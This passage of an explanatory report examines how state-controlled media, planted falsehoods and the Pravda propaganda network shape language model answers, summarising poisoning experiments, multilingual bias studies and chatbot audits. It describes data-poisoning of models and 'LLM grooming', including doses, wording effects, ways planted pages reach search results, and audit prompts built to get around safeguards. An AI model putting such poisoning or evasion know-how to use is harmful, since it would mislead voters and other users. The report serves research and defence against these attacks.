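### The same question in Chinese and English

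Outside researchers can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude without Chinese state media to see what changes. Waight and colleagues instead relied on the finding that Chinese training text has the most influence on answers in Chinese. If state-coordinated media affects commercial models, their answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

In the fourth study, the team put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into a single language, so that the nine research assistants judging them couldn't tell which was which, and asked the assistants to choose the more favorable one. For 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time on average. For 191 questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, about what chance would produce.

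The team then used AI judges to compare answers from more models, with a larger set of questions. The share of pairs in which the Chinese prompt produced the answer more favorable to China was:

| Model | Chinese prompt more favorable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Chinese prompts also tended to produce more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea, in 53.5% to 77.8% of pairs depending on the model and country. Answers about the United States and the United Kingdom showed no clear pattern, which makes it less likely that the models are more positive about everything in Chinese.

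The fifth study repeated the test with questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It used 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT's models, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Again, all the models were more favorable to the Chinese leadership in Chinese.

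The team estimated that 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat began with a request about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, 47% of users wanted the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay, and 30% wanted an answer to a question. A slanted answer can therefore end up in text that other people read without knowing its source.

These results show that the answers differ between the two languages, but not which answers are closer to the truth. English-language writing about China could be unduly negative. People who write in Chinese may also view the government more favorably for reasons other than censorship, or a developer's post-training may work differently in the two languages. A developer's choices can matter a great deal. When the team compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, DeepSeek's answers were more favorable to China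 for 99% of the prompts.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media explains the difference between Chinese and English, other countries with controlled media should show a similar difference. The sixth study tested this in 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. The team put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index from Reporters Without Borders.

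The less press freedom a country had, the more the models tended to favor it in its own language. For the countries with the most freedom, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the two GPT models were somewhat less favorable in the national language. The differences were much smaller for questions about individual leaders.

Two checks make this result more convincing. The pattern remained when the team used Spanish instead of English as the comparison language, and for three of the four models when the team used Chinese. It generally disappeared when the team asked about the United States or China instead of the speakers' own country, so a more positive tone in some languages doesn't fully explain it.

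The result is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom also differ in wealth and in how much people write online. Even if media control is the cause, Waight and colleagues point out that it works in two ways, because governments both fill the web with official text and remove criticism of themselves. A chatbot may praise the government of Turkmenistan in Turkmen because its training data repeats that praise many times or because the data contains hardly anything else. The comparison between countries can't distinguish these two explanations.

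The models in the paper were out of date by the time it appeared. Good Authority reports that a new test with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries found the same relationship with press freedom. The team also reran its analyses on recent Claude, DeepSeek and Grok models and reports that the findings hold. The pattern has lasted through several generations of models, but repeating the tests adds little evidence about its cause.

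### What carries over to election stories

Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains their combined results. This conclusion is reasonable, since there is strong evidence that state-coordinated text gets into training data, and the Llama experiment shows that such text can change answers. It remains unclear how much of the difference between languages in commercial models comes from scripted news rather than from everything else people write in those languages.

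The results on how phrases spread apply most easily to elections. If an official phrase can reach a machine manufacturer's website, a sentence about burned ballots in Marlow County can too, and a model's developers would have little reason to exclude either page.

The results about tone apply less well to the Marlow story. A model can become more likely to make the general judgment that elections are fair without learning any particular fact, but to repeat the Marlow story, its answer must include the claim that a specific event happened in a specific place. The 6,400-example figure therefore isn't a threshold for that story. The scripts also appeared over a decade, while an election rumor may matter for only a few days. None of the six studies examined web search.

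A smaller study in the paper's supplement is closer to a test of facts. The team asked three models, in 56 languages, at what age a child should receive a given vaccine dose. The models gave the age from the US schedule 65% to 78% of the time. Even for doses where the speakers' own country recommends a different age, the models gave the US age 51% to 69% of the time. This looks like a frequency effect, in which the most widely published version of a fact displaces the local one. But the team didn't count how often each version appeared in training data, and the questions didn't name a country, so the US age wasn't necessarily wrong.

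Whether a model gave the local age depended partly on the language. For doses where the local schedule differs from the US one, GPT-4o gave the local age an estimated 8% of the time when 60% of a language's speakers lived in the country, and 17% when 98% did. Waight and colleagues suggest that institutions influence models most when they publish a lot on a subject, use consistent wording, and write in a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country.

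A government that controls the press in such a country could meet all three conditions when it spreads a false story about its own election. An English-language rumor about a US county might meet the first two, but it would compete with news reports, official statements and fact-checks in the same language. Spanish is a less clear case because it is spoken in many countries and is widely used online. The Chinese results are therefore a weak basis for predicting how chatbots answer Spanish-speaking voters in the United States.

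## The Australian bushfire arson story: training models on a real falsehood

In January 2020, Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Like false election stories, and unlike the Chinese scripts, this rumor made a specific claim about who did what. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained language models on the posts and checked which parts of the story appeared in the models' answers.

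The posts distorted a real police update. On 6 January, police reported that they had taken legal action against 183 people since early November, in some cases only by issuing a caution. They had charged 24 people over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The posts presented 183 as the number of arson arrests, which supported a narrative that arsonists were to blame for the fires.

### What the models repeated

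Tian and Rizoiu continued pretraining a small model on 256,000 tokens of text. In their appendix they call it Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, but in the main text they call it Qwen3.5. In one version of the text, 100 passages based on the false posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. A second version replaced those passages with corrected posts, and a third replaced them with neutral background text. The team trained three models on each version, each with a different random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training.

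They then gave every model 12 prompts that asked for a summary, an opinion or a public briefing, for example, so each version produced 36 answers. Two people labeled the answers without knowing which model had written them. They agreed on every label in this table:

| Extra training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving a wrong number of people charged |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
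| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

Of the 15 arrest claims that followed training on the false posts, 13 came in answers to the ten prompts that never mentioned arson. Requests for a briefing drew the claim most often, in seven of nine answers. All the prompts were about the fires, however, so the result doesn't show that the story would come up in unrelated conversations.

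Only seven of the 15 answers gave 183 as the number of arrests. Others gave 133, 18 or 13. Auditors searching for "183" would have missed more than half of the answers that told the false story.

Training on the corrected posts mostly kept the model from making the arrest claim, but half of its answers still gave the wrong number of people charged, often 14. A model this small seems to retain exact figures poorly, whether the story around them is true or false.

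The size of the effect is uncertain. The arrest claim appeared in two, five and eight of the 12 answers from the three models trained on the false posts, and in at most one answer from each model in the other groups. The team also trained one model on 25 false passages instead of 100. The claim appeared six times in its answers, compared with five for the matching model trained on all 100. The experiment is evidence that a model can learn a false story from posts, but a single run with 25 passages can't show whether more repetition strengthens the effect.

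### Changing the number and the wording separately

The false posts differed from the police update in how many people they counted and in what they said police had done. To find out which difference produced the arrest claim, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages with every combination of two numbers, 24 and 183, and two descriptions, that the people had faced charges over alleged deliberate fires or that they had been "arrested for arson". They trained three new models on each combination and asked each model four questions they had written beforehand.

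| Training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people, charges | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people, arson arrests | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people, charges | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people, arson arrests | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Training on the arrest wording led models to make the arrest claim whichever number came with it, and the number 183 never produced the claim alone. Pairing the wording with the correct number did almost nothing to prevent the error. One model trained on that pairing correctly wrote "24 people" but said they had been arrested for arson.

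Models trained on the false arrest wording also never gave the true account, that people had been charged, while models trained on the charges wording gave it in at least half of their answers. The result was similar on the 12 prompts from the first experiment, where models claimed arrests in 14 and 16 of 36 answers after training on the arrest wording and in none after training on the charges wording.

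The difference may be due partly to wording rather than meaning. "Arrested for arson" is shorter and more familiar than a careful statement about alleged offences, so a small model may reproduce it more easily. Even after training on fully correct passages, only one answer in 12 gave the full account, including that the charges were still unproven.

Tian and Rizoiu also tracked the models' answers during training. A quarter of the way through, models trained on the false posts answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies to questions about how many people police had charged. By the end, they did so in only three. This fits earlier evidence that learned facts fade, but most of the early answers of 183 became 133, and no model in any group ended up giving the correct answer, 24.

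To test whether decisions became more accurate as the exact number disappeared from replies, the team applied two rules to each reply, checking whether its number was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure, 24, is below both. Wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96 as the exact number disappeared. They also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68, so the false posts can't be the only cause. All the models had been given a true statement that 183 people faced some kind of legal action, and 133 may be a garbled version of that figure.

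Tian and Rizoiu conclude that a model can keep a story after losing its number, and they compare this to how people remember the gist of something longer than its details. Their figures for the arrest claim aren't broken down by stage of training, so they don't directly show the story outlasting the number. The experiment with separate wording and numbers is better evidence because it shows that the story doesn't depend on the false number, so there is no reason to expect the story to disappear when the number does.

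When the prompt explained the difference between charges and other legal action, none of the 12 answers from models trained on the false posts made the arrest claim, although three still gave a wrong number of people charged. Accurate text in the prompt can therefore keep a learned falsehood out of the answer.

### When a direct question misses the problem

Auditors often test a chatbot by asking directly about a false claim. Tian and Rizoiu used a game about capital cities to check whether a model's answer to such a question predicts how it uses the fact. They trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on text that contained 1,000 statements of a false capital for each chosen country, such as Berlin for France. They trained matching models on text with true statements instead.

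In each round of the game, a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cities, based on a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. Because the rule is fixed, the pick can change only if the model's answers change.

In direct comparisons of the true and false capitals, the models favored the false one at least 95.8% of the time on average. But in the game, their answers led to the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of rounds, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than for the truthfully trained models. A false answer to a direct question is therefore a poor guide to how often a falsehood will affect a decision.

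False statements can also weaken a model's preference for the correct answer without reversing it. With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the smallest model still favored the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one. On the same facts, two truthfully trained models differed in this way in only about three rounds. The false statements had moved the model's preference almost to the halfway point, but a test that records only the preferred capital can't detect this.

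The wording of a request can bring out a falsehood in the same way. When the team asked one model for Chile's currency, it gave the Chilean peso. When they told it to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then gave the currency as the euro. In 231 such questions put to three models, the answer matched the false capital 63 times when the model had to name the capital first, and once when it didn't.

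The team then tried to remove the false capitals from some of the models. Further training on geography text that left out the affected countries didn't work, but training on the true statements did. After that training, the models favored the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons.

This correction didn't always restore performance in the game. In one study, false statements had completely replaced the true ones in the models' earlier training. After correction, those models picked the right city in 10.8% of rounds, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random picks. Models that received the same corrective training but had never seen the false statements scored 88.4%.

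The corrected models picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 rounds, so the falsehood itself wasn't causing most of these errors. The models had scored above 80% before the correction, but afterward their answers to the yes-or-no questions were nearly random. This suggests that corrective training can damage a model with this history in some other way.

When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they usually would on the web, corrected models still scored 82.7%, down from 88.8%. The severe failure may therefore result from unusual training, but it shows why developers should check more than the direct answer after correcting a model.

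### Evidence from other false facts

Tian and Rizoiu tested the bushfire models without post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, examined whether false beliefs survive post-training. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. In one part of the study, 0.1% of the training text favored one side of a set of comparisons. Half of the comparisons were between products, and the other half were factual, with the text favoring the false side, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest.

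After post-training, the models still favored the planted side more often than models trained without the planted text, so ordinary post-training doesn't necessarily remove a false belief. However, 0.1% of the collection was 100 million tokens, and the planted text closely resembled the test questions.

Zhang and colleagues also found lasting effects when planted text made up only 0.001% of the total, but that test used a trigger phrase that made models produce gibberish. They didn't try lower doses for false beliefs. Graf and colleagues planted comments that made up 0.001% of the text, and post-training removed most of the effect in the larger model they tested. The beliefs may have lasted in Zhang and colleagues' study because the dose was higher, although the two studies also planted different kinds of text.

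A study of medical falsehoods reported harm at this lower dose. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes how Alber, Yang and colleagues put false medical information into a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the medical center where one of the researchers is a neurosurgeon, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. But as with scripted news about Chinese leaders, text that makes up a small share of a dataset can still be much of what the dataset contains on one topic.

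NYU Langone also reports that the usual medical benchmarks didn't reveal which models had trained on the false information. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar problem when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on text that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body. The model preferred the false location in all 12 targeted tests. But on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions, it scored 69.3%, compared with 69.6% for a model trained on the truth. Only two MMLU questions ask where the spleen is, and the model answered both correctly.

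In experiments by Churina and colleagues, false answers replaced correct ones as the false share of the models' training text grew. The proportion of unclear answers changed little, which suggests that the models weren't simply becoming less certain. Early in training, models could also justify false answers fluently, such as by explaining a wrong atomic number with the statement that helium has four protons. When the team translated the questions into Russian, correct answers also became less common, but more of the replies were unclear. A falsehood learned in English may therefore affect the answers a voter gets in another language, though less consistently.

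*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed tests of how models use false facts. The researchers mainly used Llama 3.3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that had already been through post-training. For each of 24 false facts, they trained a copy of the model on 40,000 documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. The copies generally used the false facts in related tasks. In one test, the researchers taught a copy that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven.

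The team also warned the models that they had been trained on something false, and had another model argue against each false claim for four turns. For most of the claims, the models usually kept giving the false answer. The training was less effective when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

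An election rumor is more like another of the team's categories, false but believable news events. The team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. The probes failed to identify as false three of five false events dated before the model's original training data ended, and all of those dated after. A model has no prior knowledge that rules out a fire in Marlow County, so the story may be easier to teach than a false law of physics.

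Slocum and colleagues found that models usually adopted the false facts after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. When they kept the number of documents the same but made them more varied, answers to direct questions changed little, but the models used the facts much more in related tasks. This may partly explain why false capitals so rarely affected the game. Tian and Rizoiu repeated a few sentence patterns about well-known facts, whereas Slocum and colleagues used detailed accounts that also described each fact's consequences. Changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents looked made no clear difference.

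Even these tests can overestimate how thoroughly a model has adopted a belief. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found that a model could pass them and still respond to later training as if it didn't hold the belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that facts supplied in a prompt withstood push-back less well than facts learned from documents, even in models trained to adopt what the prompt said. It might therefore be easier to argue a chatbot out of a false story it found through web search than one it learned in training.

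### From arson arrests to burned ballots

The bushfire experiment tested one family of claims on a very small model, with three runs per condition. The false passages also made up a far larger share of the training text than they would in a web archive. They accounted for 1.76% of the tokens, whereas all forty Marlow County pages, if they survived among the 9.7 billion documents that Olmo 3's developers kept, would make up about 0.0000004% of the documents. The model also saw the 100 false passages within only 250 updates to its weights, so the effect of one had little time to fade before the next. These results don't show that a commercial chatbot has learned the arson story from Facebook.

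The results are best treated as a source of hypotheses about elections. Suppose an accidental fire in a Marlow County storeroom damaged 24 mail ballots, but people post online that election workers burned 2,000 to help the governor. If this story changes as the arson rumor did, a model trained on those posts might later repeat the accusation but get the number of ballots, its most easily checked detail, from neither source. It might give the number as 200 or leave it out.

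The same reasoning suggests some corrections could do harm. A page reporting that workers burned 24 ballots, not 2,000, has the right number but repeats the accusation. In the bushfire experiment, models learned the arrest claim almost as well from passages with the right number and the false wording as from passages in which both were false. A useful correction would need to say that the fire was accidental.

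Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with an election story. They would vary the number of ballots and the description of the fire separately, use a larger model with normal post-training, and try several much lower doses. They would need to label separately what each answer says about whether ballots burned, how many, who was responsible and why. The test should also include open requests, such as a briefing on the Marlow County election, because a model that correctly answers "Did workers burn ballots?" could still include the accusation in a summary.

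## The Pravda network: planted propaganda or missing reporting

In the bushfire experiments, researchers chose the text their models received. Propagandists can't do that with a commercial chatbot, so they have to publish a story and hope that crawlers or search engines pick it up. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that automatically copy and translate pro-Russian material. Researchers agree that chatbots sometimes cite these sites, but some attribute this to the network's enormous output and others to a shortage of reliable reporting on the same subjects.

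### What the network publishes

*Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes several hundred portals that repost material from Russian news outlets, social media and Telegram channels. The portals publish nothing original and have no link to the Russian media outlets of the same name. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

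The most quoted figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. The project's researchers estimated it from a small sample in early 2025. They counted 2,134 articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours, then scaled the count up to 97 sites and a full year. Some coverage, such as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, instead gives the figure as the number of articles published in 2024.

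The Serbian-language site published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles, so a different sample could have produced a very different total. The estimate is probably too low because the sample left out some of the busiest sites. The site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined.

DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* counts more than 3.7 million articles, including 394,400 aimed at France, 376,700 at Germany and 244,700 at Moldova. Moldova has about 2.4 million people, so that is roughly one article for every ten residents.

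These totals count every page, including copies of the same story. The American Sunlight Project found identical articles on many of the sites, and English versions of the sites add more copies. A developer who removes duplicates, as Olmo 3's developers did, would discard most exact copies before training.

### The LLM grooming hypothesis

The American Sunlight Project judged that the network's most likely audience was the programs that collect text for search engines and language models, rather than people. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing false material in bulk in the hope that language models will learn or retrieve it.

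Its main evidence is that the sites serve readers badly. They have no search function, their photos overlap other parts of the page, and scrolling often stops working. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. At least half of the 67 Telegram channels linked to the network had eight subscribers or fewer.

The American Sunlight Project also considered two other motives and accepted that all three could apply. The network might be trying to saturate the internet so that people come across its stories and other websites quote them. It might also want people to see the same story in several places, since repetition makes a claim easier to believe. DFRLab's 2025 account also mentions reaching a wider audience and getting around sanctions on Russian media. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026)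 describes social media channels that avoid EU sanctions in a similar way, by translating Russian material without crediting its source.

The timing of the network's launch is weak evidence that it was built in response to ChatGPT. A report by the American Sunlight Project dates the network to February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but a footnote in the report gives early 2022. The later date may apply only to the sites with "Pravda" in their names. If the network began in early 2022, its founders didn't build it in response to ChatGPT, although they could have adapted it later.

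The sites' poor design does not prove that they target chatbots either, since a cheap automated operation aimed at people might look much the same. Viginum found that the sites use search engine optimization (designing pages to rank higher in search results), but this helps them reach people as well as chatbots.

There is better evidence that some propagandists want to influence AI. John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI" by promoting Russian narratives. However, Dougan is known for a different operation from the Pravda network, one that uses fake local news sites.

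### Two audits with different results

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) reported a test of ten chatbots on 15 false narratives that the network had spread. Analysts asked about each narrative in three ways: as an innocent user looking for facts, with a leading question, and as a malign actor trying to produce misinformation. Some of the malign prompts included instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards.

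The chatbots repeated the false narrative in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22%, and did neither in 18.22%. For example, NewsGuard asked the chatbots why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Six of the ten repeated the story as fact, although Zelensky had not banned the app, which had never been available in Ukraine.

Alyukov and colleagues got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. On 22 April 2025 they gave each of 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported the false claim.

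| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating or supporting the false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers linking to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

The audits' rates of false answers differ by a factor of more than six, but their rates of links to Pravda, which reflect how often chatbots find the network's pages, are fairly close.

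### Why the rates of false answers differ

The prompts probably account for much of the gap. A third of NewsGuard's answers came from prompts that deliberately sought misinformation, and NewsGuard did not publish separate results for them. Without those 150 answers, the rate for the other two prompt styles could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 50%.

Alyukov and colleagues took five of their prompts from NewsGuard's report. Another three concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and the remaining five closely matched obscure details in Pravda stories, such as names and figures.

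The difference in scoring matters less. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats the claim with only a caveat urging caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues asked whether the answer confirmed the claim. An earlier NewsGuard audit, which found a rate of 31.75% in 2024, gives an idea of how much counting such answers adds. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* reports that 152 of the 570 answers in that audit repeated a false story outright and another 29 did so with a disclaimer. Leaving out the 29 lowers the rate only to 26.7%.

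The choice of chatbots may also matter. NewsGuard included several that Alyukov and colleagues did not test, such as Perplexity, Mistral's le Chat and Inflection's Pi, but did not publish results for individual chatbots. Rates varied widely even among the four chatbots in the smaller audit. Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers and accounted for 14 of the 21 answers that did so.

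Companies could also have fixed some failures in the weeks between the tests. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 and turned to the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site. But Copilot supplied almost all the Pravda links that Alyukov and colleagues found in April, so it can't have stopped completely.

Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for treating chatbots that flagged a claim as disinformation as if they had repeated it. The first criticism is fair, because outsiders can't check how typical the published examples are. The third is only partly right, because NewsGuard's rules count an answer as a debunk if it identifies the claim as misinformation, but not if it merely advises caution.

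In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard tells people who can't reproduce its results that it usually tests claims in the month they are spreading, and that chatbots begin to cite debunks and reliable reports as these appear. This is a good reason not to treat a later, lower rate as proof that the earlier one was wrong, but it is less convincing for the March audit, which used narratives from almost three years of the network's output.

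According to NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time. That figure includes answers that neither repeated nor refuted a claim, so the comparable figure for March is 52%, not 33%. Better safeguards, new reporting or a different choice of claims could each explain the fall.

### Do data voids rule out planting?

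Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that chatbots would cite Pravda sites in response to many kinds of prompt if LLM grooming had worked, but mainly where reliable sources were scarce if data voids were the cause. The results matched the data-void explanation. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 14 came from the NewsGuard prompts and 20 from the obscure prompts about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The three broad prompts produced none.

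This is good evidence that the network has not taken over chatbots' answers on well-covered subjects. It doesn't show that planting failed, because even successful planting would produce citations mostly on obscure subjects, where planted pages face little competition.

Guerra and colleagues' planted pages appeared in 42.3% of answers when the team used an established website or submitted a new page to Google. The overall rate was only 31%, so pages left for search engines to discover on their own must almost never have appeared. A lack of other information was therefore not enough to get a planted page into answers, and the page also had to be visible to search engines.

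Alyukov and colleagues considered whether the network targets data voids. They argue that it would then focus much more on niche stories, whereas it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the same subject. This is a reasonable argument against careful targeting, but a network that copies nearly everything will sometimes have the only page on a subject without anyone choosing it.

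An invented event also creates its own data void. Journalists don't write about a ban on Truth Social that never happened, so the first pages about it will be false. Reliable pages appear only after someone checks the rumor. In such cases, the chatbot would probably have answered correctly if the false page hadn't existed or a clear correction had, so it makes little sense to treat either the propaganda or the missing reporting as the sole cause of the false answer.

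The network's size may therefore matter more because it covers many stories than because it repeats each one. Guerra and colleagues published only one page per falsehood, so their experiment can't show whether a hundred copies would have worked better. Researchers could test this by publishing one page for some invented stories and many for others, then adding an accurate page for half the stories in each group. If chatbots repeated the stories with many pages more often, that would be evidence that repetition matters in search as well as in training.

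The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because if chatbots improve once debunks appear, as NewsGuard argues, missing reporting must be part of the explanation. The two sides still emphasize different risks. Alyukov and colleagues worry that exaggerating the threat helps propagandists, who like to overstate their influence, and can lower trust in reliable media. NewsGuard worries that the network will keep adding domains faster than AI companies can block them.

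Neither missing reporting nor Pravda links can explain most of the false answers. Only four of the 21 supporting answers in the April audit used a Pravda link as support, and Gemini, which gave most of the 21, supplied few or none of the links. In NewsGuard's audit, 151 answers repeated a false narrative, but only 56 answers in the whole audit linked to a false Pravda story, so at least 95 of the 151 had no such link. Some had none because two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. In other cases the chatbot may have found the story on another website, learned it in training, or accepted the premise of the question.

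NewsGuard also acknowledges that blocking the network would leave chatbots exposed to the same stories in Russian state media and other original sources. So a chatbot that repeats a story found on Pravda sites did not necessarily get it from them.

In 30 of the 34 answers that linked to a Pravda site, the chatbot did not support the false claim, but only one of the 30 identified the site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented the site as one of several conflicting sources. A voter who reads such an answer might conclude that the facts are in dispute when only one side has any evidence.

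### Russian state sources in answers to broader questions

Data voids don't easily explain all citations of Russian propaganda. In *Talking points*, a study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on five subjects related to the war in Ukraine. Each subject had a neutral question, a biased one, and a malicious one that demanded sources for a fixed opinion. Each chatbot answered every question in five languages, giving 300 answers in total.

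Nearly 18% of the answers cited a source that the study attributed to the Russian state, but only two links in the study came from the Pravda network. Most of these citations must therefore have been to other sources, such as the state broadcaster RT.

The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. The neutral questions included whether NATO countries were divided over the war and what the main obstacles to peace were. News organizations cover subjects like these constantly, so a complete lack of reporting can't explain citations on them.

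The data-void explanation may still be partly right. Nearly a quarter of answers about Ukraine's military recruitment cited Russian state-attributed sources, about ten percentage points more than answers about war crimes, for which chatbots found UN press releases and Reuters reports. Maristany de las Casas suggests that gaps in search results could explain the difference. But the questions also weren't equally provocative across subjects, and the study didn't count the reliable pages available on each.

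The effect of wording suggests another cause. When a question asks for evidence of one opinion, a search engine finds pages that share that opinion, even if better pages exist elsewhere. For example, when asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited the same English-language RT article each time. It found the article on an Azerbaijani website that had reposted it, so blocking RT's own domain would not have prevented the citation.

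AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a much higher figure from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, which found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of answers about global conflicts. Like the ISD figure, this measures the sources chatbots use. A chatbot can cite propaganda to reject it, so neither figure is a rate of false answers.

### Looking for the network in training data

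The audits mostly concern search. A model that had learned the network's stories in training could repeat them without a link, so a test that counts links would miss them. In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* looked for the network in Common Crawl. By then DFRLab considered it almost certain that the network aims to influence language models.

In November 2024, Common Crawl's archive contained 37 pages from the network's main English-language site. A year later it contained about 40,000. The site publishes a sitemap, a machine-readable list of its pages that helps crawlers find them. Common Crawl's crawler began saving many more of these pages in late 2024, and DFRLab thinks the crawler had started to rate the site as more valuable.

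Even if a single crawl of roughly 2 billion pages included all 40,000, they would make up 0.002% of it. Their share of the pages on a particular subject, such as supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, could be much higher. DFRLab did not measure this share, so its prediction that the pages will almost certainly skew future models' answers goes further than its evidence.

The team then tested whether a model had memorized propaganda. They used the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B because post-training can hide what a model has memorized. They gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could reproduce the rest.

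Llama completed a January 2023 RT article about the biological laboratories almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the team could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages.

The two figures count different things, so the smaller number did not necessarily have the larger effect. The 17 captures were of one article, while the 10,000 pages came from a whole site and may have included many articles that the crawler saved only once. A site can therefore have many pages without any one article appearing often enough for a model to memorize it.

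Filtering could also explain the difference. Meta removes duplicates and scores pages for quality before training, and it may have discarded most or all of Reliable Russian News. The same process should have reduced the 17 captures of the RT article, so the model may have learned the article from copies on other websites. DFRLab attributes the memorization to the number of captures, but it would need to test RT articles with fewer captures to support that claim.

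None of this shows whether Llama learned anything from the Pravda network. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles and well before Common Crawl held more than a few English ones. A newer model would be a better test, but companies rarely release large base models.

How a site loads its text can matter as much as how much it publishes. DFRLab also examined Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Many of their pages load the text with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved those pages without the articles. Press releases on some of the same sites didn't have this problem, and Llama could complete one about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary on the Iraq War.

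DFRLab warns that only a few hundred malicious documents can compromise a large model, but that number comes from the experiment with planted trigger phrases, not political stories. It also says retraining is the only fix once a model has learned propaganda. That claim is probably too strong, since Tian and Rizoiu's corrective training restored most models' preference for true capitals, though sometimes with side effects.

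Some developers exclude the Pravda network from their training data as a precaution. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a model trained without it or websites under EU sanctions. But the network's material can enter training data indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network on Wikipedia, which many developers use for training. If an editor has summarized a Pravda article there, removing Pravda's own sites won't remove the summary.

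### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

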